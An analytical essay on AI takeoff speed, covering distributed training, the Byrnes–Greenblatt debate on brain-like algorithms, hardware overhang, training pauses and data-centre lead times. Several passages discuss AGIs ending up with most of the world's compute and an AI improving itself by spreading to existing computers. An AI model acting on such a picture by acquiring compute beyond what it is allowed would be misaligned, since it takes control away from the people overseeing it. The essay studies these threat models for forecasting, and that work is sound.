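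Extra chips don't speed up a training run if the algorithm has to take many steps one after another. Suppose a system learns from one experience at a time and needs ten billion updates of 10 milliseconds each. The run would take about three years on any number of chips. LLM training avoids this by learning from millions of tokens in each update, so it needs far fewer updates. The developer of a sequential algorithm could still use extra chips to test more ideas or run more copies of the system, but the copies would speed up learning only to the extent that they could combine what they had learned.

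An algorithm that reads far more data from memory per operation than LLM training does would leave most of the arithmetic capacity of existing chips unused. If it does only two operations each time it reads a 2-byte weight, or one operation per byte, an H100 runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed. At that rate, the 200,000 H100s and H200s in Colossus 1 would do about as much arithmetic as 700 H100s at full speed, or somewhat more because the H200's memory is faster. Newer Blackwell chips have the same problem. Each reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, but its arithmetic is faster too, so it still needs about 300 operations per byte to reach full speed.

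LLM inference has the same difficulty when a model serves one person at a time. Companies avoid this by answering hundreds of people at once, so the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. That wouldn't work for an AI that kept learning after release and had different weights for each user or robot.

Researchers looking for a new algorithm will probably experiment on GPUs, because those are the chips they can get. An idea that runs at 0.3% of a GPU's speed probably won't produce impressive results unless it needs very little compute. So an algorithm that looks worth scaling up will probably run tolerably well on existing chips, or its developers will have found a version that does. This is a reason for optimism about reuse, but it is little help in estimating how much speed the chips would lose.

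### Whether scattered sites can act as one

A developer that rents compute from several owners will have chips at many sites. Inference can run at each site separately, but a single training run across all of them is harder because the sites must share updates to the model's weights.

In the usual method, called synchronous training, each site has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the sites average their proposed changes to the weights so the copies stay the same. For a model with a trillion weights, each site's changes take up two terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. To exchange these in ten seconds, two sites need a link of 1.6 terabits a second in each direction, which large sites with their own optical fibre can manage. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the same exchange would take 27 minutes after every step.

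The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the link between them. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which hardly affects a ten-second training step. But the same delay would make it impractical to split a single layer across sites, because the chips would have to exchange data hundreds of times per step.

The sites can communicate much less if they synchronise less often. Each site trains alone for, say, 500 steps, then the sites average their accumulated changes and continue from the result. In the example above, this reduces the required speed from 1.6 terabits to 3.2 gigabits a second. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be a worse model than ordinary training would have produced. This problem usually grows with the number of sites.

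Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, trains one model across separate groups of chips that rarely exchange data. With eight groups and models of fewer than a billion weights, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. DeepMind researchers later tested it on models of up to 10 billion weights and found that its performance penalty compared with ordinary training shrank as the models grew. The largest LLMs are perhaps a hundred times bigger than the largest model tested.

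Developers have trained much larger models across several sites, but mostly sites with fast connections. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in multiple data centres at once. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. It reported that the chips spent about 93% of the run computing, and that most of the remaining time went to recovering from hardware failures. That is a small loss, but neither company gave the distance between its sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training", so other developers may not do as well. Rainier's chips are in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Albergotti describes them as sharing Anthropic's work, but they could do that without ever working together on the same training run.

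Training runs over ordinary internet connections have been far smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than Grok 4 used. The chips were busy 83% of the time when spread over three continents, and 96% when all in the United States. These figures measure lost time but not any loss in the model's quality, which is harder to measure without training it again at one site.

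Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant data centres because it uses much of its compute to generate attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. But chips are much less efficient at generation because they produce each attempt one token at a time. If they reached 5% utilisation while generating and 40% while learning, generation would take 73% of the chip time. Its share would be higher if the developer discarded some attempts.

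A site that generates attempts needs only a copy of the model and a supply of tasks. It does not have to exchange data with other sites while it works, and an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes up only about 400 kilobytes. Updating the model's weights takes more data, but sending a trillion weights at one byte each takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Generating the attempt takes more than half an hour at 50 tokens a second, so some attempts will come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Training can tolerate this up to a point.

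In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated attempts on their own machines, and a central cluster used them to update the model. The arrangement worked, but at a tiny fraction of the scale a leading developer would need.

### Using all existing compute for one AI

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about trends in AI hardware, considered whether a developer could increase its training compute a hundredfold within months. He thought that a leading training system of 2027 to 2029 might use about 5 gigawatts. A hundred times that is 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States, so a developer could not build it in months. He also expected that, even with the chips, developers would not have enough text to continue ordinary LLM training at that scale, though training on video might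 help.

Nesov found it more plausible that someone would work out how to use all the world's existing compute to make a single AI smarter, even with the chips spread across many places and connected by slow links. He pointed to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. But he noted that nobody had shown this to be useful, or even to work, at the relevant scale.

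As he noted, the existing stock would not quite give him a hundredfold increase either. The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 used roughly 18 gigawatts, at a little over 900 H100e per megawatt. That is 90 times the 200 megawatts that Dylan Patel gives as an upper limit for the main training phase of Anthropic's Mythos. It is less than four times the 5 gigawatts that Nesov expected a few years later, although the stock will also have grown by then.

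The technical evidence supports part of Nesov's argument. Sites with slow links can generate attempts on the same chips that now serve customers. It is less clear that a model would learn much from a hundred times as many attempts. Once it has tried a problem often enough to find good solutions, it learns less from further attempts, so the developer would need many more problems. The developer would also have to expand the central cluster to train on all the extra attempts, or else discard most of them.

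Nesov expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would quickly solve such problems. He thought all the compute would then be worth more when used by AGIs than in its previous uses, and that AGIs would end up with it unless the world intervened. This assumes that the AGIs could find a good method before they had the extra compute, and that owners would sell. Long contracts and competing labs could delay sales by more than a few months.

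### Compute that is hard to reuse

Some chips, such as older ones, would add less than their H100e suggests. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 but draws more than half as much power. It would also slow down newer chips in a synchronous run. But old chips make up little of the total. If the stock triples every year, at most a ninth of it is more than two years old.

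Some chips designed only for inference lack the memory for ordinary training. The first chips from the start-up Groq have 230 megabytes each, so a model with a trillion weights would need more than 4,000 of them at one byte per weight. Such chips could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning if the developer had a version of its model that ran on them.

Small sites can do the same if their chips together have enough memory to hold the model. These sites are poorly suited to synchronous training unless they have unusually fast links, and each one needs its own contract and technical support. Each extra site with a copy of the weights is also another place they could be stolen from. A developer might accept that risk for a model it had already released, but probably not for one it believed was close to superintelligence.

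Location can rule out large sites too. Anthropic says it adds capacity in democratic countries where the supply chain will be secure, a policy that would exclude data centres in China. It also says some customers in finance, healthcare and government need their data to stay in their own region.

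## How much existing chips would give a new kind of AI algorithm

A developer whose algorithm needed only a few chips could ignore the market for data centres and the supply of new chips. Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive roughly this way. Ryan Greenblatt expects early versions of any new algorithm to need large clusters, and he thinks that stage would last long enough for compute to matter.

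### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes sees the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies it is small, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, science and rockets. From this he concludes that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm far better than LLMs, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence. In 2025 he guessed that someone would find it in 5 to 25 years.

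His next premise, which he defends in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), is that this algorithm would need very little compute. The brain passes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals through its synapses each second, and he allows one arithmetic operation for each signal. A sensible program would need far fewer operations than a simulation of neurons, so he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one PC with this GPU could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

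Byrnes's estimate of memory is less certain. He first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing 100 would take several of them, but Byrnes kept his headline probabilities. Others have made much higher estimates. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 people's estimates for human-level AI was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3,600 times the speed of an RTX 4090.

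Byrnes thinks training would also take little compute. Turning a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio at several hundred million for LLM-like systems. In 2025 Byrnes estimated that the new algorithm would need 1,000 times less training compute than the LLMs of 2022. Using GPT-4 as the baseline, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about two months on ten H100s at 35% utilisation. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which doesn't quite match his other figures, but a small company could afford the training under any of them.

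The premise that matters most for takeoff is Byrnes's estimate that once the new algorithm does anything impressive that LLMs can't, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, estimates millions of person-years for that gap. Byrnes's reason is that LLMs become useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like algorithm has to work things out from scratch. He thinks any missing piece that would keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing much that LLMs can't. He expects the algorithm to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence in at most two years, and he doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run.

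If Byrnes is right, neither compute scaling speed nor compute production speed limits the takeoff, because the developer has enough chips from the start. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, and the stock at the end of 2025 is nearly that large. Its 16 million H100e can perform up to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second, enough to run 160 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each. At the Metaculus figure, the same chips would run about 53,000 copies.

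### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agrees that AI could go far beyond human ability. He mainly rejects the premise that little research remains after the first impressive results. The core ideas of modern LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, yet developers needed many years of research to turn them into today's models. He expects the first useful versions of a new algorithm to be weak and wasteful. They might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at some narrower tasks. Researchers would then spend a long time closing the gap with the brain, and compute could limit that work.

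He therefore also rejects the one-GPU premise for early versions. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. In 2025 he gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100e would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth two years of overall AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He guessed that takeoff would take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

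Byrnes answers that a version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain may not do anything impressive. His claim covers only the period after the algorithm starts doing things LLMs can't, and the long stretch of poor results would come earlier. He also doubts that the first success would come from one of the largest clusters, because people run far more experiments on small ones. A start-up or university group might find the algorithm and improve it on the machines it already had.

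Another participant in the discussion argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they were added. If there are 20 such parts, a developer who has found a few of them should already have a weak but working system. An objector compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine gradually, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

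Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation. They could train it on human text with, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make early versions useful sooner and the later rise more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. A person who hears something strange asks what it means, and he doubts that she would learn better if she automatically repeated it. Greenblatt replied that LLMs trained to imitate computer code get better at many other things, so they must be learning more than repetition. Greenblatt has the better evidence, but all of it comes from LLMs, and Byrnes's claim is about an algorithm that nobody has.

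Both sides use the board game Go as an example. Byrnes compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to skilled human level took a lot of work, but making it superhuman took little more. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute improved its play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. By that estimate, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

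*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) estimates that when more general AI matches top humans, a tenfold increase in effective compute would improve it by only about 1.2 standard deviations. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips. At that rate, a climb of about 5.5 standard deviations, like the one described for Go, would take nearly 40,000 times as much effective compute. No developer could get that from existing chips alone, so most of it would have to come from better algorithms.

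Byrnes prefers to compare LLMs to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, which were decent but limited. Greenblatt points out that this comparison favours a slower story, in which LLMs already do a large share of human work and the new algorithm overtakes people over a year or two with vast amounts of compute. He also takes the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, but only by about two to one, which shouldn't sway anyone already confident in Byrnes's view.

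### Training a learner on existing chips

A participant in the discussion put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 to buy in 2025. Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would give only 6 × 10²² over 20 years, so the larger figure is the more cautious one. A learner 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a site the size of Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100e at 35% utilisation, this takes:

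> 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

That is less compute than xAI used for Grok 4. A leading developer could start such a run on chips it already had, and a smaller company could do it after one large rental deal. So being 1,000 times less efficient than the brain wouldn't by itself make a developer wait for new chips. The result is quite different at 100,000 times less efficient, where the run needs 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

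| Chips used | 1,000 times less efficient | 100,000 times less efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 H100e (Colossus 1) | 33 days | 9 years |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 6 days | 19 months |
| 6.4 million (40% of the stock) | 37 hours | 5 months |
| 16 million (the whole stock) | 15 hours | 2 months |

In the worse case, even OpenAI would have to take over a large part of the world's chips to finish a run within six months. It might manage one such run, but not the many that research usually takes.

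Total compute depends on the number of runs as much as on the efficiency of each. One reader of Byrnes's earlier work thought he expected 10 to 100 full training runs before one produced something as smart as a person. A hundred runs at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each need as much compute as one run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the right-hand column applies to them too. This makes Greenblatt's case stronger than his figure of 1,000 implies. However, researchers can test many ideas on small versions first, which might be enough if the algorithm behaves the same way at every size.

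How long the developer needs so many chips depends on how quickly the algorithm improves. *Thoughts on hardware* quotes an OpenAI measurement of a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain would take about 13 years. Byrnes expects it to come much faster, because once researchers understood the main idea, they could draw on some 100,000 published neuroscience papers about details of the brain. A young algorithm probably has easier improvements left than a mature one, but that is a weak reason to expect the gain to take a few months instead of 13 years.

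The times in the table also assume that the algorithm suits AI chips and that thousands of chips can work on one learner. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines one copy of an AI reading about trucks while another watches a programme about baking. If nobody can merge what the copies have learned, a single learner would have to run at about 220 times human speed to get 20 years of experience in 33 days. However, Byrnes assumes that faster thinking, parallel learning and less wasted time would together make training at least 100 times faster than a human childhood.

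### Running many copies

The chips that train an AI system can later run copies of it. The number of copies depends on whether the algorithm is inefficient only while learning or also while running.

Suppose running the algorithm is also 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. The Colossus-sized site could complete 11 training runs a year, each using as much computation as one copy would in 20 years of work, so it could instead run about 220 copies at human speed. The world's whole stock of chips could run about 12,000. That would be a valuable workforce, but smaller than the staff of many large companies. The developer would want more chips immediately, so compute scaling speed would determine how quickly the number of copies grew.

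If the algorithm is inefficient only in training, and running it takes no more computation than a brain does, the same site could run 220,000 copies as soon as training ended. The world's whole stock of chips could run 12 million. This is lower than the earlier figure of 160 million because it is based on a higher estimate of the brain's computation and only 35% utilisation. If each copy needed 100,000 times as much computation as a brain, the whole stock could run only about 120 copies.

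Limited memory could reduce the number of copies further. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for eight copies that store 10 gigabytes each but not for one that stores 100. If each copy kept learning, the copies couldn't save memory by sharing one set of weights.

### Hardware overhang

The idea that powerful enough chips could exist before the right algorithm is older than LLMs. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone could write the software. Hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so whoever wrote the software could run it at high speed or run many copies of it. The change would be more sudden than if hardware had been the last obstacle.

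Nick Bostrom called this surplus a hardware overhang in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. An overhang lowers the difficulty because the AI can get better results by spreading to existing computers. Byrnes uses the same formula. He expects a fast takeoff mainly because he thinks improvement will be easy, even if nobody puts much more effort into it.

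People now use "overhang" for two things. One is headroom, the chips that other companies are using and a developer could take over. The other is a hardware overhang, which exists when a better algorithm makes the installed chips more than sufficient, even if the developer acquires no more of them. If OpenAI had found an algorithm 100 times more efficient at the end of 2025, its own 1.7 million H100e would have done the work of 170 million. Its headroom was about ninefold, so also taking over every other chip in the world would have raised the total gain to about 900-fold.

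The difference matters because chips already in use are hard to take over. The developer of an inefficient algorithm would have to outbid other customers for a large share of them. A developer with an algorithm as efficient as Byrnes expects could run thousands of copies on a fleet that is small by today's standards.

### Whether faster progress or fewer chips would reduce it

Some people have argued for developing AI quickly so that less hardware is available when human-level AI arrives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The arithmetic supports this if the stock of chips grows at the same rate either way. If the stock triples every year, an algorithm that arrives three years earlier has 1/27 as many chips to run on.

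In practice, the growth rate of the chip stock changes. AI companies speed up their progress partly by buying more chips, and each success brings in money to buy more. The important question is whether algorithms or chips advance faster. A thought experiment from a later online dispute illustrates this. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years, AI would arrive 20 years later, but the takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of progress in every technology happened overnight, powerful AI and the chips to run it would both arrive tomorrow.

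In early 2024, newspapers reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. His critics thought this contradicted his argument about overhang, since more factories would mean more chips for the next algorithm to use. A defender answered that chips built for LLMs might be useless to a very different AI. He also thought that developers who used each new batch of chips immediately would notice dangers while their systems were still growing. On this view, the worst outcome is for people to neglect AI for 20 years while general-purpose chips keep getting cheaper.

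The critics have the stronger argument on the number of chips. A factory owner will make whatever sells best, and extra supply for LLMs leaves other factories free to make general-purpose chips. Constant use of the chips gives developers experience, but someone could still find an algorithm that needs far fewer chips.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly imagine an AI that takes a large fraction of the world's compute to run, which seems to leave no overhang. If it is clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, there could soon be a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such gains because a data centre draws as much power as a small city, while a person draws about as much as a large light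 bulb. If the early AI needs that much compute only for training, the same chips can run many copies of it once training ends.

They also think intelligence has thresholds, citing the gradual change from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans, which left other animals no time to adapt. This is a reason to doubt that gradual growth in compute guarantees a gradual change in what AI can do. The argument doesn't include an estimate of where a threshold might lie or how much compute an AI would need to cross it. They also reject the wider case for racing, arguing that even if rushing reduced the overhang, developers still wouldn't know how to make an AI care about what they want it to.

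Byrnes gives Altman's argument little weight for a different reason. He thinks that if one gaming GPU is enough for the new algorithm, it has long been too late to limit the supply of chips. People already owned about 130,000 RTX 4090s when he wrote this in early 2023. A smaller stock of chips would still mean fewer copies of the AI. Slower growth in that stock would help much more if Greenblatt is right that early versions need large clusters.

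### Pauses in training

A pause in large training runs adds to the overhang if chip deliveries continue. If the stock of chips triples every year, it grows ninefold during a two-year pause. Better algorithms also add to the overhang if researchers keep running small experiments. Algorithms have historically improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with a tripling of the stock, that rate would let the world's chips do about five times as much after one year.

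A year of chip deliveries alone would cut training on the whole stock from two months to three weeks for the learner that is 100,000 times less efficient than the brain. OpenAI could do the run in about six months instead of 19 if it kept its share of the stock. A developer that had been waiting could therefore make a larger jump on the day the pause ended than in any week without a pause. One participant in the dispute over Altman's plans worried most about capping training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade, because anyone who broke the cap could quickly train a far more powerful AI than everyone else had.

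However, a pause could still delay takeoff even if it made takeoff faster once it began. The extra time might allow better safety research or new rules, and someone who values that time highly could accept a larger jump at the end. The size of the jump depends on chip orders during the pause. A pause of a few months would hardly change deliveries, because companies have already committed to most of their orders. During a pause of several years, developers without new models to sell would probably order fewer chips, so the stock would grow more slowly than in these calculations. A pause that also covered chip production or installation would limit the overhang more directly.

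During a pause, developers could use new chips to serve customers and then move them to training when the pause ended, so training compute could jump suddenly even if no chips had sat idle. A rule that ended the pause in stages, with a slowly rising limit on training compute, would prevent this jump as long as everyone obeyed the rule and regulators could detect large training runs.

Limits on large training runs would do little to prevent Byrnes's scenario. He thinks researchers will develop the new algorithm by testing small models and publishing their results, which such limits would not restrict. If he is right about how much compute the algorithm needs, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

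## How fast new data centres can be built and powered

Once a developer has taken over all the running chips it can get, it needs new chips and a building with power and cooling to house them. Companies have recently taken about 16 months to go from empty land to opening the first buildings of a large site, and two years or more to reach a gigawatt. A six-month takeoff would be over before a site started at its beginning could open, so only sites already under construction would help.

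### From empty land to working chips

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows the steps in building and powering a data centre. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the site's history from satellite images, permits and company statements.

The project had an advantage because its site already had a substation, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a usable level. After being expanded in 2024, the substation could power the first two of the eight planned buildings. Workers began clearing land for those two at the end of May 2024. Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia GB200 chips in June 2025, while workers were still fitting out Building 1. Epoch thinks the building was fully running by late September, 16 months after land clearing began. It held 127,000 H100e and had 103 megawatts of IT power, the capacity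 available to computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% at most sites.

Building 2 followed in December, two more in May 2026, and another two by 10 September. Epoch estimates that the remaining two opened around 1 November, 29 months after work began. The full site has about a million H100e.

Much of this work overlapped, so the total lead time is shorter than the sum of the steps:

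> Lead time ≈ land and permits + the slowest of power, buildings and chips + installation and testing

A company can apply for permits before it has raised the money, and it can order chips and build a power plant while it constructs the buildings. Getting the chips three months early doesn't help if the substation still arrives last. The company can't install the chips until a building has power and cooling, but it can open a site one building at a time and use the first chips while it constructs the rest.

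Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts working 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. For a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI adds six months to the builder's completion dates. These are rules of thumb, and some buildings take longer. At Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, Epoch AI did not count four buildings as working until seven months after the last of them got its roof.

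Testing is especially important before a large training run, because one faulty chip or cable can hold up thousands of others. Romeo Dean, who forecasts AI hardware, and Dwarkesh Patel estimate in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, plus time to debug each new generation of chips. Epoch's dates mark when the chips were ready for use, so the first big training run may have come somewhat later.

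Vladimir Nesov gave a shorter estimate based on Colossus 1 and Abilene. He estimated about nine months to build the buildings, substations and cooling, then two to three months to install the chips. Installation in Abilene's first building took about as long as he estimated, but the first racks arrived about a year after land clearing began, which is longer than his nine months.

### Epoch's ladder of lead times

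In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a lab invests in compute.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | About 2 |
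| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From these figures, Epoch infers that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. There are four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, and the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. Without the last row, the estimate falls to eight months per step, because three tenfold steps add two years. Epoch also uses eight months in its article, and calls four months plausible.

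A long lead time doesn't by itself slow growth. If a company triples its orders every year, its deliveries also triple every year, however long each order takes. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if the company waits for the results of one order before placing the next.

In mid-2025, Epoch estimated OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, because it assumes that the delays accumulate. If each tenfold increase instead added a single year, the total delay would be less than two years, equivalent to slowing growth from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

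That assumption fits Epoch's separate argument that investors will scale up in steps. The second phase of Colossus 1 cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so a cluster a thousand times larger might cost $10 trillion. Nobody would risk that much on uncertain returns, so investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide about the next one. As each step takes longer to build, they also wait longer to learn whether the next is worth funding.

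Epoch has several doubts about its conclusion. Investors might learn to use tests of a model's abilities to predict returns, without waiting for sales. Enough money or political will could shorten construction, and so might automation. In a fast takeoff, the argument about cautious investors would probably fail first, because AI that visibly improved every week would give them a reason to pay for several steps at once, though they would still have to wait for construction.

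### How actual builds compare

Epoch's records of large sites allow a rough test of the ladder. The table below draws on the Abilene page and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *Meta Hyperion*. Times are measured from the start of land clearing.

| Site | Land clearing | First phase | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW in 16 months ($15.1 billion) | 910 MW in 25 months ($34.5 billion) |
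| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW in 16 months ($3.9 billion) | 824 MW in 29 months ($31.2 billion) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW in 8 months ($9.1 billion) | 946 MW in 16 months ($35.8 billion) |
| Hyperion (projected) | December 2024 | 1,632 MW in 36 months ($61.8 billion) | |

New Carlisle and Abilene match the ladder fairly well. Each cost a little over $30 billion and took between two and two and a half years. Colossus 2 took only 16 months at a similar cost. However, the ladder measures time from the decision to build, and these records start when machines were already on the land, so the full lead times were longer by an amount satellite images can't show.

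A data centre's measured build time can depend heavily on which date counts as the start. Seven buildings at New Carlisle were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch dates land clearing to seven months before that start and has the same buildings running two months later than DataCenterNews does, for a total build time of 16 months.

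SpaceXAI's record times also depended on existing buildings. The original Colossus was built in 122 days in a disused appliance factory, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says the company had been told to expect two years. Colossus 2 began with a warehouse. Other developers could do the same if they found a suitable empty building with enough power nearby.

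Colossus 2 also took longer to come online than early reports suggested. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that 200 megawatts were running after six months and that more than a gigawatt was possible within the quarter. Satellite images from that month show enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines were not fully connected. Epoch dates the first working cluster to October 2025 and puts the site near a gigawatt of IT power in June 2026.

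Hyperion, in Louisiana, will take longer than the others because its first phase is so large. Epoch projects 4.1 million H100e there at the start of 2028, about four times as many as at Abilene. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* says the campus will grow to five gigawatts of IT capacity. When Epoch last updated its page, in September 2026, it had found no concrete evidence of that much capacity at this site alone.

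### Whether lead times have grown since 2025

Construction of these sites' first phases shows no sign of slowing. The first phases at New Carlisle and Abilene each took 16 months, and the first phase of Colossus 2, which started later, took eight. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is true of their first buildings, but Abilene as a whole takes longer.

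Companies have often missed the expected dates for larger sizes, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when several sites would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Based on Epoch's later records, roughly converted from IT power to total power, New Carlisle seems to have reached a gigawatt around March 2026 instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. The date for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has moved from May 2026 to some time in 2027, partly because of a change in counting. Epoch removed six buildings from the Prometheus total after learning that they were not for AI, according to its *Changelog*.

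Delays of two to four months may reflect optimistic forecasts more than slower building. The delay at Abilene became known in April 2026, when Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running there, half of what Epoch had assumed. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished from the air a month earlier. Many smaller projects are also late or won't happen. SynMax, which sells satellite data, says nearly 600 data centre projects totalling over 30 gigawatts were originally due to open in 2026, and that about 200 totalling 10 gigawatts now seem likely to.

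A slowdown could also show up in the size of the largest site. According to Epoch AI, that size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The world's compute stock has grown at about the same average rate since 2022. The largest site grew from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in June 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e and 1,246 megawatts.

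Epoch's projections suggest that this growth will slow. If the record kept doubling every seven months from June 2026, the largest site would have nearly 7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Hyperion, the largest site projected for that date, is due to have 4.1 million, which implies a doubling time of about ten months. Companies could add chips to other sites faster than Epoch expects, but projects already under way have slipped. In 2025 Epoch expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now gives the second quarter of 2028.

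The two Colossus sites fit the estimate of a year per tenfold increase surprisingly well. The same company took four months to reach 100,000 H100e at the first site and 16 months to reach 11 times as many at the second. But this is only one comparison, and the company built Colossus 2 in stages, with a quarter of that compute working after eight months. Epoch's IT power estimates are also approximate, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The records so far support longer waits for bigger sites, but they don't show whether each tenfold increase adds four months or twelve.

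### Getting the power

A gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, and few places have that much to spare. For two decades, data centre companies used power equipment left behind by closed steel mills and car factories, as *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains. New sites are too large for that, so their developers have to wait for grid power, generate their own electricity, or both.

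Connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes over five years, according to the same essay. The operator has to check whether existing lines can carry the extra electricity, and may need to build new ones. Most lines have room except when demand peaks. A Duke study cited in the essay found that the grid would have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That is nearly four times the total capacity of the 99 sites Epoch tracks. The data centres would need batteries or generators to keep training runs going during those hours.

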